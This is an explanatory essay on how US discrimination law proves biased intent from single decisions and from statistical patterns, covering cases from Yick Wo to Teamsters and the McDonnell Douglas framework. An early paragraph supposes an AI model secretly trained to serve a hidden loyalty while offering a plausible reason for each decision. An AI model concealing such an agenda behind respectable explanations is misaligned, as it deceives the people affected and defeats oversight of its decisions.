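# Proving biased intent from patterns and from individual decisions: discrimination law and its use for AI systems

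## What does it mean to prove that a decision was biased?

Discrimination law forbids governments, employers, landlords and lenders to treat people worse because of traits such as race, sex or religion, which lawyers call protected characteristics. It consists of constitutional provisions, statutes and court decisions. Much of the difficulty in applying it is proving bias. Since the nineteenth century, American courts have struggled with how to show that a decision-maker is biased when each decision seems reasonable on its own.

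Suppose a hiring manager at a delivery company makes 300 close choices in a year, each between a man and a woman with about equally good applications. The manager writes down a respectable reason every time. One man had driven the same routes before, another had warmer references, and one of the women seemed unsure of her hours. An honest person might well have made the same choice in any single case. Yet the manager chooses the man 240 times, while someone indifferent to sex would have done so about 150 times. That second figure assumes the applications really were equal, which is usually disputed in real cases. Any bias would be visible only in the total, and the total doesn't show which decisions were biased.

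An AI model raises the same puzzle because it makes thousands of judgment calls and can produce a plausible reason for each, even if someone has deliberately trained it to serve a hidden interest (a secret loyalty). *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, attributes the legal difficulty to the fact that such a system's intent may be impossible to discern, even though anyone can observe its outcomes.

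### Three claims against one employer

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, bars employers from refusing to hire people because of their race, color, religion, sex or national origin. The delivery company could face three claims under Title VII.

A woman the manager turned down could sue for disparate treatment. She would have to prove that the company intentionally treated her worse because she is a woman.

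Suppose that the company also makes every applicant lift a forty-kilogram parcel unaided. The rule is the same for everybody and nobody adopted it to keep women out, but far more women than men fail. A disparate impact claim challenges the rule itself. Since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), such a claim has traditionally required no proof of intent. The company can defend the rule by showing that the business needs it, which will be hard if its parcels never weigh more than fifteen kilograms.

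The 240 choices out of 300 would support a pattern-or-practice case. In such a case, the government or a group of applicants claims that turning women away was the company's "standard operating procedure", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court used in *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), a case about truck drivers. The claim is still one of intentional discrimination, but it concerns the organization's regular conduct, so a few isolated incidents are not enough. Statistics are usually the main evidence.

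Pattern cases and impact cases are easy to confuse because both rely on statistics. In a pattern case the statistics are evidence of why the company acted as it did, while in an impact case they describe the harm itself, and the company must justify its rule whatever its reasons were. The same facts can support both kinds of claim. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) warn in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* that work on algorithmic fairness often equates disparate treatment with any use of a protected characteristic, which leaves out intent, and disparate impact with any unequal outcome, which leaves out justification.

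### "Because of" and "in spite of"

The Supreme Court gave intent its modern meaning in two 1970s decisions on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which binds governments. Courts use much the same idea of intent in disparate treatment claims under statutes, but the statutes differ on how large a part a protected characteristic must have played in the decision.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Washington v. Davis* (1976), rejected applicants to the Washington, D.C., police force challenged Test 21, a vocabulary and reading test that Black applicants failed at four times the rate of white applicants. Without alleging that anyone had meant to exclude them, the challengers argued that this disparity was enough to make the test unlawful because nobody had shown that it predicted job performance. An appeals court agreed, applying the standard used in Title VII employment cases.

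The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an official act does not violate the Constitution solely because it falls more heavily on one race. The challenger must trace the disparity to a discriminatory purpose. The justices worried that a test of effects alone might invalidate a whole range of tax, welfare and licensing laws, which weigh more on the poor, and so on the average Black citizen, than on richer white people. They also thought the facts of the case pointed away from a hidden purpose. The department had actively sought Black recruits, who made up 44 percent of new officers since August 1969, roughly their share of people in their twenties in the recruiting area.

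A court may still infer purpose from all the facts together, including unequal effects, and sometimes a disparity is so stark that no innocent explanation is believable. Legislatures may also forbid unjustified effects by statute, as Congress had done for employment. How far courts will let such statutes reach is unsettled. On April 29, 2026, the Court significantly narrowed racial challenges to electoral maps under the Voting Rights Act in *Louisiana v. Callais*, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026). IMLA, an association of municipal lawyers, describes the new test as shifting the focus from discriminatory results to discriminatory intent.

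The U.S. Supreme Court left "purpose" undefined in 1976 and defined it three years later in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts ranked every veteran who passed a civil service examination above nearly all other candidates, whatever their scores, and more than 98 percent of the state's veterans were men. Helen Feeney, a state employee who was not a veteran, got the second-highest mark in a 1971 examination for a job with the Board of Dental Examiners. The preference dropped her to sixth, behind five male veterans, and a veteran with a lower score eventually got the job.

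The legislature must have known that women would be harmed. One judge in the lower court argued that this harm was as inevitable as a coin landing heads down when tails is up, so it made little sense to call it unintended. The argument has precedent, since criminal and civil courts commonly presume that people intend the natural and foreseeable consequences of what they do.

Seven of the nine justices rejected it. Justice Potter Stewart wrote for them that discriminatory purpose means the decision-maker chose a course "at least in part 'because of,' not merely 'in spite of,' its adverse effects" on a group. On their reading, Massachusetts wanted to reward veterans and tolerated the disadvantage to women. The words "at least in part" mean that the forbidden reason need not be the only one.

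Stewart still treated foreseeability as evidence of intent. He wrote in a footnote that when harm to a group is this inevitable, a court can draw a strong inference that the decision-maker wanted it. But he called an inference "a working tool, not a synonym for proof", and here the rest of the evidence ran against it. The preference had begun as help for a small number of aging Civil War veterans, its wording had always covered women who served, and it also disadvantaged many men. Justice John Paul Stevens put the number disadvantaged at 1,867,000 men and 2,954,000 women, close enough in his view to refute the idea that the state meant to favor men as a class. He voted to uphold the preference, although in *Davis* he had written that the line between purpose and effect was not nearly as bright as that case's majority opinion suggested.

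Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting with Justice William Brennan, found the majority's logic "neither simple nor compelling". He argued that a legislature that sets out to help one group may also mean to hold another back. He instead compared men with women. In Massachusetts, 47 percent of men over 18 were veterans, against 0.8 percent of women. He also noted that until 1971 the state had exempted jobs "especially calling for women" from the preference, which in practice kept women in low-grade clerical work. He took this as a sign that the state had understood the preference's effect on women and chose to soften it only in jobs it already considered women's work. The majority read the exemption as a leftover from the 1890s, when it preserved an existing practice of single-sex hiring.

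The dispute over history rests on a disagreement about who should lose when the harm was foreseeable but the motive is unclear. Marshall would have made the state prove that sex played no part, but the majority left the burden of proof on the challenger, which has shaped discrimination law ever since.

### Hatred, confession and knowledge

Under the "because of" test, the decision-maker's feelings don't matter. A manager who likes women but chooses a man because he thinks the drivers would be happier with one has still decided because of sex. In *Teamsters*, the U.S. Supreme Court recounted that when a Black city driver asked to move to long-distance routes, his terminal manager answered that there would be "a lot of problems on the road" with white people and asked him to give the company a little time. The manager may have borne him no ill will, but he put off the request because of race.

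The legal standard is the same whichever group a decision favors. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), a heterosexual woman claimed that a state agency had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and then given her old post to a gay man. Several appeals courts had required extra evidence from plaintiffs who belonged to a majority group. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains. Favoring some applicants because of a protected characteristic is therefore as unlawful as rejecting others out of hostility.

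Proving intent doesn't require a confession. The U.S. Supreme Court said in *Davis* that a discriminatory purpose need not appear on the face of a law. Justice Stevens added in a concurrence that the best evidence of intent is frequently what actually happened, since it is unrealistic to make victims uncover a decision-maker's state of mind. He also warned against invalidating an otherwise legitimate decision because one participant had a bad motive: "A law conscripting clerics should not be invalidated because an atheist voted for it." Neither *Davis* nor *Feeney* deals with people who are sincerely unaware of what motivated them. This gap is a problem because a hiring manager with 300 tidy files may believe everything in them even if bias influenced the decisions.

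Knowing a rule's effects is not enough to establish intent. In the lifting test example, suppose the manager requires applicants to lift forty kilograms, knowing that most of those who fail will be women. There is discriminatory intent if twenty kilograms would be enough for the job and the manager chose forty to reduce the number of women, but not if the manager keeps the test because the company's parcels weigh forty kilograms. The rule has the same wording and excludes the same people in both cases, so proof of intent has to come from other evidence.

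### How courts weigh the proof

Some evidence of bias is direct, meaning that it establishes the reason for a decision without any inference. In *Teamsters*, a personnel officer told a worker who had applied for a long-distance job that he had one strike against him: "You're a Chicano". Such remarks are rare, especially from people who have taken legal advice. Most plaintiffs rely on circumstantial evidence, meaning facts from which a court can infer the reason, such as a stronger candidate being passed over, an explanation that keeps changing, or a total that heavily favors one group. Circumstantial evidence can be just as good as direct evidence. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate opinion in *Ames* that the Congressional Research Service summarizes, called some of the distinctions that courts draw between the two kinds artificial.

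Either way, the plaintiff in a civil case must prove her claim by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that her account is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires much stronger proof, beyond a reasonable doubt. A judge in a civil case who thinks it 55 percent likely that sex motivated the manager should find for the woman. If the judge thinks the chances are exactly even, the company should win.

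She starts by establishing a prima facie case, which is enough evidence to require an answer from the employer. In *Ames*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) repeated the usual formula, under which the plaintiff must show that she applied for an open job, that she was qualified, and that the employer turned her down in circumstances that suggest discrimination. This light burden rules out the most common innocent explanations, that there was no vacancy or that she could not do the work. If the court believes her evidence and the employer stays silent, she wins.

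In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court decided what the employer must do next. A state agency had dismissed a woman during a reorganization and kept a man who had worked under her. Its director testified that he dismissed her and two colleagues because the three had not worked well together. The appeals court required the agency to prove that this was the true reason and that the man was better qualified. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected both requirements. It held that the employer has only a burden of production, which means it must offer admissible evidence of a lawful reason. The plaintiff keeps the burden of persuasion throughout, which means she must convince the court that the employer discriminated on purpose. She can do so by showing that a discriminatory reason more likely motivated the employer, or that the stated reason was a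 pretext and not the real one.

The appeals court had feared that an employer with so light a duty would make up respectable reasons. The justices replied that the explanation must be clear and reasonably specific, so that the plaintiff has a fair chance to attack it. This requirement helps a plaintiff expose an invented reason, such as a bad reference that never existed. It helps much less when the stated reason is true of the applicant but was not why the manager rejected them, and in a close call the employer can nearly always find such a reason.

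## How is intent proved from a single decision?

Most rejected applicants can't show a court an admission of bias, only the rejection and any reason the employer gave. The U.S. Supreme Court set out a three-step order of proof for such cases in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). The applicant makes a prima facie case, the employer gives a lawful reason for the rejection, and the applicant then tries to show that the reason is a pretext.

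### One rejected mechanic

Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist in St. Louis, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a 1964 layoff. He believed the company's employment practices were racist and joined a "stall-in", in which protesters stopped their cars on the roads to the plant to block the morning shift. The next summer the company advertised for mechanics and rejected Green when he applied.

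The Supreme Court held that Green could make his prima facie case by showing four facts: he belonged to a racial minority, he had applied for an open job that he could do, the company had rejected him, and it had kept looking for people with his qualifications. These facts don't directly show a motive, but together they require the company to explain why it rejected him.

Courts adapt the four facts to the case. Before *Ames*, some courts also required majority-group plaintiffs to show "background circumstances" at this first step. In *Ames*, this could have been proof that a gay person had made the decision or that the agency had a pattern of disfavoring straight employees.

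McDonnell Douglas said it had rejected Green because of the stall-in. The justices accepted this as a lawful reason because Title VII does not require a company to rehire someone who has unlawfully obstructed its business.

Green then had to have a fair chance to show that the stall-in was a pretext. The justices thought the most useful evidence would be that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done comparably serious things against it. They also mentioned the company's treatment of Green while he worked there, its reaction to his lawful protests, and its general record of employing minorities, including statistics. When the case went back for trial, the judge found that the company had rejected Green because of his part in the protests and not because of his race, and an appeals court agreed in 1976.

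### When the court disbelieves the employer

*Burdine* left the burden of persuasion on the plaintiff throughout, but lower courts disagreed about what happens if she proves that the employer's stated reason is false. Some thought she should win automatically, while others required further evidence that the false reason covered up discrimination in particular.

The Supreme Court split five to four over Melvin Hicks's case. Hicks was a Black shift commander at a Missouri halfway house, and his employer said it had fired him for repeated rule violations. The trial judge didn't believe this explanation, because other supervisors had committed worse violations with little consequence and Hicks's boss had provoked the final quarrel to create grounds for firing him. But the judge ruled for the employer because Hicks had not shown that the campaign against him was motivated by race rather than personal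 dislike.

In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), the majority held that a judge who disbelieves the employer's reason for a dismissal may find discrimination but doesn't have to. An employer may lie to hide a grudge, a favor to a relative, or some other embarrassing motive that Title VII doesn't forbid. Justice David Souter, writing for the dissenters, objected that the rule helps employers who lie and that plaintiffs would now have to disprove explanations nobody had put forward. Hicks's employer, for example, had never argued that his boss simply disliked him.

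Some appeals courts read *Hicks* as requiring extra evidence of discrimination in every case, even when the employee had disproved the employer's stated reason. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000). Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, was fired, supposedly for keeping poor attendance records. He showed that his records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had fired him because of his age. The Court restored the verdict, holding that a prima facie case and good grounds for disbelieving the employer are usually enough for a jury to find discrimination, but not if the evidence plainly points to some other lawful motive.

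A false reason is therefore strong evidence of intent, but it is not the same as intent. The rule seems logically right to me, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on who hears the case, since two juries can disbelieve the same employer and draw opposite conclusions about intent.

### What exposes a pretext

The justices suggested that Green use evidence about comparators, people of a different race who are alike in the relevant respects. This evidence tests the company's stated reason directly, because a company that overlooks the same conduct in white workers probably had another reason for its treatment of the Black worker. But close comparators are hard to find. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled in 2019 that a comparator must be similar "in all material respects", which ordinarily means having the same supervisor, the same rules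 and a similar record. Law360's *Justices Turn Away Mexican American Teacher's Bias Suit* reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of a teacher who had lost because he had not shown that teachers of other races were treated better.

An employer's changing explanations can also be evidence of biased intent. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), the retailer had given different reasons at different times for rejecting a Hispanic applicant, and a federal appeals court held that this was in itself evidence of pretext. A jury may also suspect pretext when an employer departs from its normal procedure, for example if the delivery company normally checks references but skips them for one man, or starts to value route experience only after reading the applications.

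Remarks can also help prove intent, depending on who made them and when. Courts often discount "stray remarks" by people who had no part in the decision. In *Ash v. Tyson Foods* (2006), two Black workers at an Alabama poultry plant lost promotions to white men, and they testified that the manager who made the decision had called each of them "boy". An appeals court held that the word was not evidence of bias without a racial adjective before it. The Supreme Court disagreed because the word's meaning may depend on tone, context and local custom.

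### When the stated reason is true but incomplete

Many decisions have several real reasons, though looking for a pretext suggests there is only one. Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, was the only woman among 88 candidates for partnership in 1982. The firm put her candidacy on hold. Some partners had genuine complaints about how harshly she treated staff. Others called her "macho" or recommended "a course at charm school", and the partner who told her the decision advised her to dress more femininely and wear make-up.

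In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), six justices agreed that once a plaintiff proved that her sex had played a real part in a decision, the employer had to persuade the court that it would have made the same decision anyway, not just offer an explanation. The Court had already used this approach in *Mt. Healthy* (1977), a free-speech case. An employer that succeeded would escape liability altogether.

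Congress changed that result in 1991. Under the amended Title VII, a plaintiff wins by proving that a protected characteristic was "a motivating factor", even if other factors also motivated the employer. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision anyway is still liable, but the remedies are limited. The court can declare the conduct unlawful, order the employer to stop discriminating and award lawyers' fees, but it can't award damages or order the employer to give the plaintiff the job. In *Desert Palace v. Costa* (2003), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove such a claim with circumstantial evidence alone.

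Several other laws require but-for causation, meaning the employer would have decided differently if the characteristic had been different. The Supreme Court has applied this standard to age discrimination, to retaliation under Title VII, and to race discrimination in contracts under Section 1981, an 1866 statute. A but-for cause need not be the only cause.

Suppose the delivery manager scores applicants out of 100 and secretly adds three points to each man's score. A man who scored 80 before the bonus then beats a woman who scored 82, and the bonus is a but-for cause of her rejection. If the man had scored 84, he would have beaten her without the bonus. Sex would still be a motivating factor in that decision, so she could win under Title VII, but not under a statute that requires but-for causation.

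The closer the candidates are, the less bias it takes to change the result. If they are exactly equal, a secret bonus of a tenth of a point for one of them is a but-for cause of the decision. The legal standard of causation is therefore easy to meet in a close call if someone can prove the bonus exists, but a bias that small may leave no trace in the file.

### Why judgment calls resist this method

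Courts don't ask whether the employer chose well, and judges often say that they do not sit as a "super-personnel department". In *Burdine*, the Supreme Court held that misjudging the candidates is not in itself unlawful, though it may be evidence of pretext. Under Title VII, an employer may prefer warm references to long experience. A court that second-guessed every such preference would end up running the business, and there is no particular reason to think it would run it better than the employer.

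Employers may also be honestly mistaken. In *Elrod v. Sears, Roebuck* (1991), the Eleventh Circuit ruled against a man who said he was fired because of his age. The company said it fired him over accusations of sexual harassment. The judges considered whether his managers believed he had harassed anyone, and found it irrelevant whether he actually had. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio and three other states, is stricter and expects the employer to have relied reasonably on specific facts. Under either rule, proving the employer wrong is not enough, and a manager who sincerely thought a woman seemed unsure of her hours has a good defense even if she was sure.

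A plaintiff might instead argue that she was the better candidate. Courts accept this as evidence of pretext, but often only when the gap in qualifications is large. The appeals court in *Ash* required a difference so plain that it would "jump off the page and slap you in the face". The Supreme Court called that wording unhelpful and imprecise but didn't supply its own. It did mention another test the same appeals court had used, that no reasonable person could have preferred the successful candidate. A plaintiff can never meet that test if the decision was a judgment call, meaning one on which reasonable people could differ.

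Clara Watson's case shows how the three doctrines work in practice. Watson, a Black teller at a Texas bank, applied for four supervisory promotions in about a year and got none. According to the Justice Department's *Brief For The United States As Amicus Curiae*, supervisors at the bank filled posts using their own judgment and some standard criteria, and their superiors rarely overruled them. The bank gave a reason for each choice. The trial judge found that Watson had a prima facie case but had not shown that the bank's reasons were pretexts. An appeals court agreed, although she also had statistics about the bank's treatment of Black workers. In 1988 the Supreme Court sent the case back so that the lower courts could consider disparate impact.

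A biased judgment call is still unlawful, and a manager may reveal the bias by writing a careless email, changing the criteria halfway through or explaining the decision differently to two people. But the usual evidence of pretext will be missing if a careful manager chooses the man every time for a reason that is true and reasonable and that the manager sincerely believes is relevant.

### Should courts keep the framework?

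Critics say the three steps distract judges from the only question that matters, whether the employer discriminated. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, wrote in *Brady v. Office of the Sergeant at Arms* (2008) that arguing over the prima facie case was usually "a largely unnecessary sideshow" once the employer had given its reason. He thought the court should go straight to whether all the evidence would let a jury find discrimination.

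The dispute matters most at summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a case needs a trial. Under the federal rules, a case should go to trial if a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. *McDonnell Douglas* dates from a time when judges, not juries, decided Title VII cases, and it describes how to reach a final decision. A judge who asks at summary judgment whether the plaintiff has proved pretext may therefore demand proof that the plaintiff should have to provide only at trial.

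Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, made this argument in a separate opinion in *Ames*. He also objected that the framework has no basis in Title VII's text and doesn't fit claims in which discrimination was one motive among several. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the framework applies at summary judgment.

Three months earlier, the same two justices had dissented when the Court declined to hear *Hittle v. City of Stockton*. SHRM's *Supreme Court Denies Review of Religious Bias Case* reports that the California city dismissed Ron Hittle, its Christian fire chief, after he attended a church-sponsored leadership summit during working hours. Lower courts ruled for the city without a trial. Thomas thought Hittle had ample evidence of discriminatory intent, and wanted the Court to decide whether the framework "remains a workable and useful evidentiary tool" (quoted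 in Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway*, 2026).

Some appeals courts already let plaintiffs proceed without satisfying the burden-shifting framework. Ahmed Ismael, an Iraqi-born sheriff's deputy in Georgia, claimed that his department fired him for reporting race bias. Greenberg Traurig's *Beyond Burden Shifting* (2026) describes how the trial court rejected his claim because he had not shown pretext, and saw no need to decide whether a "convincing mosaic", meaning all the circumstantial evidence taken together, could support it separately. The Eleventh Circuit revived the case in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Iraqi Arab Georgia Deputy Gets New Shot at Race Reprisal Trial* (2025) quotes the judges as writing that the framework was never meant to be the "sine qua non", or essential condition, of getting past summary judgment.

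The best argument for keeping the framework is that employers know why they made a decision and applicants don't. Once an applicant proves four simple facts, the employer must commit to a specific reason, which the applicant can then investigate. Without the first two steps, a judge might dismiss a case with little evidence before the employer had explained anything. Courts have also read the statute this way for fifty years, Congress has amended the statute without removing the framework, and many states have built it into their own law.

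These advantages come mostly from the first two steps, while the strongest criticism is of the third. Courts could still require the employer to explain its decision early, but let a plaintiff reach a jury without disproving that explanation. She would still need some other evidence of bias. The change would help most with judgment calls, because the employer's stated reason is often true in those cases.

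The Supreme Court has repeatedly declined to take up the question. In January 2026 it refused the petition of Julio Licinio, a demoted medical school employee in New York. His lawyers at the Pacific Legal Foundation had pointed to suspicious timing and a university representative's admission about the reasons for his demotion. Two more petitions came before the justices' conference of September 28, 2026, as Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test* reported. One was from William Shelton, a Black housing-authority police officer in Ohio, who had lost because the courts accepted that his employer fired him over rap videos he had posted. His lawyers asked the Court to overrule *McDonnell Douglas* or at least decide whether plaintiffs must disprove the employer's reason, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Potential Castaway Part 2*. The other was from Emily Laughlin,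 who had sued Miami-Dade County for disability discrimination.

The Supreme Court probably declined to hear both Shelton and Laughlin. Its *Order List* (2026) of October 5 does not include either case among those the Court sent back to lower courts or those on which it asked for the government's views. Later that month, the Court also refused a fired Black career counselor's request to revisit the framework, as Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit* reported. If the Court had agreed to hear Shelton or Laughlin, it would ordinarily have held her petition until it decided that case.

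## How can a pattern of decisions prove intent?

A manager with a true and reasonable explanation for every rejection can often win when the rejected applicants sue separately. In a pattern case, the court looks at the decisions together and reasons by elimination. The delivery company's manager chose men in 240 of 300 close calls. That might have been luck, or the men might have been better qualified in some way the manager could lawfully consider, such as knowing the routes. If neither can explain the total, a preference for men is the best explanation left.

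A calculation can show that luck is an unlikely explanation for the pattern, but it can't rule out lawful differences. If the men really did know the routes better, the total would be just as lopsided and the calculation would give the same result. Most of the argument in pattern cases is therefore about which lawful explanations are plausible and who has to produce the evidence for them.

### The San Francisco laundries

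In 1880, San Francisco made it a crime to run a laundry without the consent of the city's board of supervisors, unless the building was brick or stone. The ordinances didn't mention nationality, and fire was a real danger in a city where nine-tenths of the houses were wooden. But about 310 of the city's 320 laundries were in wooden buildings, and Chinese immigrants owned about 240 of the 320.

Yick Wo had run a laundry on the same premises for 22 years. The fire wardens had inspected his stoves and found them safe, and the health officer had approved his drains. The board still refused him consent in July 1885. A local court then fined him $10 for operating without it, and the sheriff jailed him when he didn't pay.

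The city admitted the facts that decided the case. The board had rejected applications from Yick Wo and 200 other Chinese owners, and had granted every application from non-Chinese owners except Mary Meagles's. More than 150 Chinese launderers had been arrested, while about eighty laundries with non-Chinese owners kept operating in wooden buildings without interference.

In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered Yick Wo's release. It held that a law "fair on its face" still denies equal protection if officials apply it "with an evil eye and an unequal hand". Yick Wo had met every fire and health requirement, so safety could not explain the refusal, and the city offered no other reason. The Court concluded that the only reason was hostility to the applicants' race and nationality. According to the American Institute in Taiwan's annotated reprint of the decision, this was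 the first time the Court had inferred discrimination from data about how officials applied a law.

The city gave no reason for the refusals, and that mattered almost as much as the numbers. If it had shown that the refused laundries all stood in the most crowded blocks, where a fire would spread fastest, the inference of hostility would have been much weaker, even with the same split between Chinese and other owners.

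The record of permits was enough for the Supreme Court, so it did not decide why the supervisors had passed the ordinances. Judge Sawyer, who had heard a companion case in a lower federal court, thought everyone in San Francisco knew that the aim was to drive the Chinese laundries out. He pointed out that the rule covered a territory at least ten miles by fifteen, including farmland and empty sandbanks where a laundry fire threatened nobody. He still ruled against the launderer, in deference to California's highest court.

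It also objected that the ordinances set no standard for the supervisors to follow in granting consent, so an official could refuse a safe laundry without giving a reason. The justices quoted a Maryland court's warning, from a case about steam engines, not race, that such a power can serve "partisan zeal", favoritism and other motives "easy of concealment and difficult to be detected and exposed".

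### When the pattern is not so stark

Few officials leave a record as one-sided as San Francisco's. In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court described what other evidence a court may consider. Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb, had 64,000 residents in 1970, of whom 27 were Black. A nonprofit developer wanted to build 190 subsidized townhouses there, and as a condition of the federal subsidy, it had to market them in a way that would produce racial integration. The land was zoned for single-family houses, and the village board voted six to one against rezoning it.

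An appeals court ruled against the village because of the refusal's "ultimate effect" in a region that remained heavily segregated. The Supreme Court reversed. Under *Washington v. Davis*, the developer had to prove that a discriminatory purpose was one of the village's motives. The justices listed the kinds of evidence that could help prove it.

A court can start with a decision's effect, then look at the history behind it, especially any earlier official acts with a discriminatory purpose, and at the events just before it. The justices wrote that they would have had "a far different case" if the village had always allowed apartments on the site and had banned them only on learning of the developer's plans. Departures from the usual procedure may also suggest biased intent, as may a decision that goes against the factors the officials normally treat as important. Minutes, reports and remarks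 made at the time can show what the officials were thinking. In extraordinary cases the officials may have to testify, although legal privilege often prevents this. The justices did not present the list as complete.

The justices accepted that sometimes a pattern is so clear that race is the only possible explanation for it. One of their examples was *Gomillion v. Lightfoot* (1960), in which Alabama had redrawn the boundary of the city of Tuskegee from a square into a figure with 28 sides. The new boundary excluded all but four or five of the city's 400 or so Black voters and no white voters. The justices wrote that the inquiry is "relatively easy" with a pattern like that, but that "such cases are rare." In all other cases, a court must look at evidence beyond the effect.

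The developer lost on the remaining evidence. By its figures, minorities made up 18 percent of the Chicago area's population but 40 percent of the income groups eligible for the townhouses, so the refusal arguably affected them more. But the village had zoned the area for single-family homes since 1959. It had adopted its policy on where apartments could go long before the developer appeared, and had used the policy to reject other projects. The planning commission had also held two extra hearings, partly for the developer's benefit. Some residents who spoke against the project may well have disliked the idea of Black neighbors, but the trial judge found no proof that the board shared their motive. It seemed odd that nobody had asked the village's own planner for an opinion, but the justices gave this no weight because the developer hadn't shown that the village normally consulted the planner.

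The village's defense succeeded mostly because it had been consistent. It had made similar decisions about other people's land under a rule older than the dispute. A decision-maker who weighs each case afresh without a fixed rule lacks this defense, but it is also harder to show that they departed from their normal practice.

The justices also noted that they had accepted less extreme patterns as proof in jury selection cases because of the nature of the task. They didn't elaborate, but the difference is that a town may have dozens of respectable reasons to refuse a building permit, while a county has far fewer lawful reasons to call so few jurors from one ethnic group year after year. That happened in *Castaneda v. Partida*, which the Court decided two months later.

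### The long-distance drivers

Hiring falls in between, since employers may select people on many grounds but not all. In *Teamsters*, the Court explained how a pattern can prove intent in hiring. The federal government sued T.I.M.E.-D.C., a trucking company with 51 terminals, claiming that it kept Black and Spanish-surnamed workers out of its best driving jobs, those of the "line drivers" who hauled freight between cities. The government also sued the drivers' union over the seniority rules, which the Court upheld.

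According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the company had 6,472 employees on March 31, 1971, of whom 5 percent were Black and 4 percent had Spanish surnames. Of its 1,828 line drivers, eight were Black and five had Spanish surnames, together 0.7 percent. The company had hired all eight Black drivers after the litigation began. Apart from one man in Chicago in the 1950s, it had not regularly employed a Black line driver before 1969. All 57 line drivers in Atlanta were white, although just over half the city's population was Black. None of the 374 line drivers in Los Angeles was Black.

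Open Casebook's *Pattern-or-Practice Discrimination*, a law school text, calculates how unlikely this was to happen by chance. If Black workers had held line-driver jobs in proportion to their 5 percent share of the workforce, they would have held about 91. The standard deviation, which measures how far a count normally strays from its expected value by chance, is about 9.3, so the actual count of eight is roughly nine standard deviations too low. This makes only chance improbable, so the casebook goes too far when it treats any explanation other than intentional discrimination as extremely improbable. The gap would be just as large if hardly any of the company's Black workers had been able to drive a truck.

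The justices did no such calculation. They went through the company's lawful explanations instead.

The company argued that population figures prove little because they include people who are too old or too ill to drive, or who live too far from a terminal. The justices answered by comparing the company's own drivers. In 1971, 62 percent of its white drivers were line drivers and the rest drove locally, while 7 percent of its 180 Black and Spanish-surnamed drivers were line drivers. These men were already driving the company's trucks, so age, health and distance could hardly explain the difference. In any case, the justices wrote, no refinement of the statistics could hide the "glaring absence" of minority line drivers, which the appeals court had called "the inexorable zero".

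The company also blamed low turnover. It said it had done little hiring since Title VII took effect in July 1965, when its line drivers were almost all white. The justices thought this argument would have been forceful if true, but the company had hired hundreds of line drivers between July 1965 and January 1969, and none was Black. In 1971, 16 of the 116 line drivers it hired were Black or Spanish-surnamed. The justices held that this improvement could not undo the earlier violations.

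Finally, the company said that it had hired the best-qualified applicants. The justices replied, quoting one of their jury cases, that "affirmations of good faith in making individual selections" cannot rebut evidence of systematic exclusion. This may be the most important sentence in the opinion for judgment calls. The delivery manager's 300 respectable reasons are affirmations of this kind. Each may be true of the applicant it describes, but together they don't explain why the close calls went to men four times out of five.

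The company also argued that an imbalance could never be decisive evidence, because Title VII does not require employers to give any group preference in order to correct a racial imbalance. The justices agreed that the law requires no particular balance, but they treated a large and lasting imbalance as a "telltale sign" of discrimination because they assumed that fair hiring will in time produce a workforce roughly like the community it comes from. That assumption is reasonable for jobs that many people can and want to do, but much weaker for jobs that need rare skills. The justices said that evidence about the pool of qualified applicants would be relevant.

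### What the government had to prove first

The company and the union wanted the government to prove its case one worker at a time, using the three steps of *McDonnell Douglas*. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this approach and described a two-stage trial instead.

At the liability stage, the government must show that discrimination was the company's "standard operating procedure". Senator Hubert Humphrey told Congress in 1964 that a motel chain would meet this description if it practiced racial discrimination throughout all or a significant part of its system. The government need not yet show that each person it hopes to help was a victim.

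Once the government has made a prima facie case, the employer must show that the proof is inaccurate or insignificant. It might show that the imbalance dates from before the law took effect, or that it made too few decisions in the period for a pattern to be meaningful. The justices set no limits on the kind of evidence an employer may use, but the employer has to explain the overall result if the government relies on it.

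In her individual case, Clara Watson, the bank teller, had to discredit the bank's reason for denying her each promotion. In a pattern case, the court can find intentional discrimination without deciding that any particular reason was false. If the employer fails to rebut the case, the judge can order it to stop discriminating, keep records of its future decisions and report on them regularly. At the later, remedial stage, the court decides which workers should receive jobs or money.

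### Can numbers do it alone?

The company argued that statistics alone can never prove a pattern of discrimination, or even establish a prima facie case. The justices replied that the government had not relied on statistics alone. Its witnesses had described more than forty specific instances of discrimination, which had "brought the cold numbers convincingly to life". The trial judge found that the company had ignored requests from qualified minority applicants, misled them about openings and requirements, or held them to different standards from white applicants.

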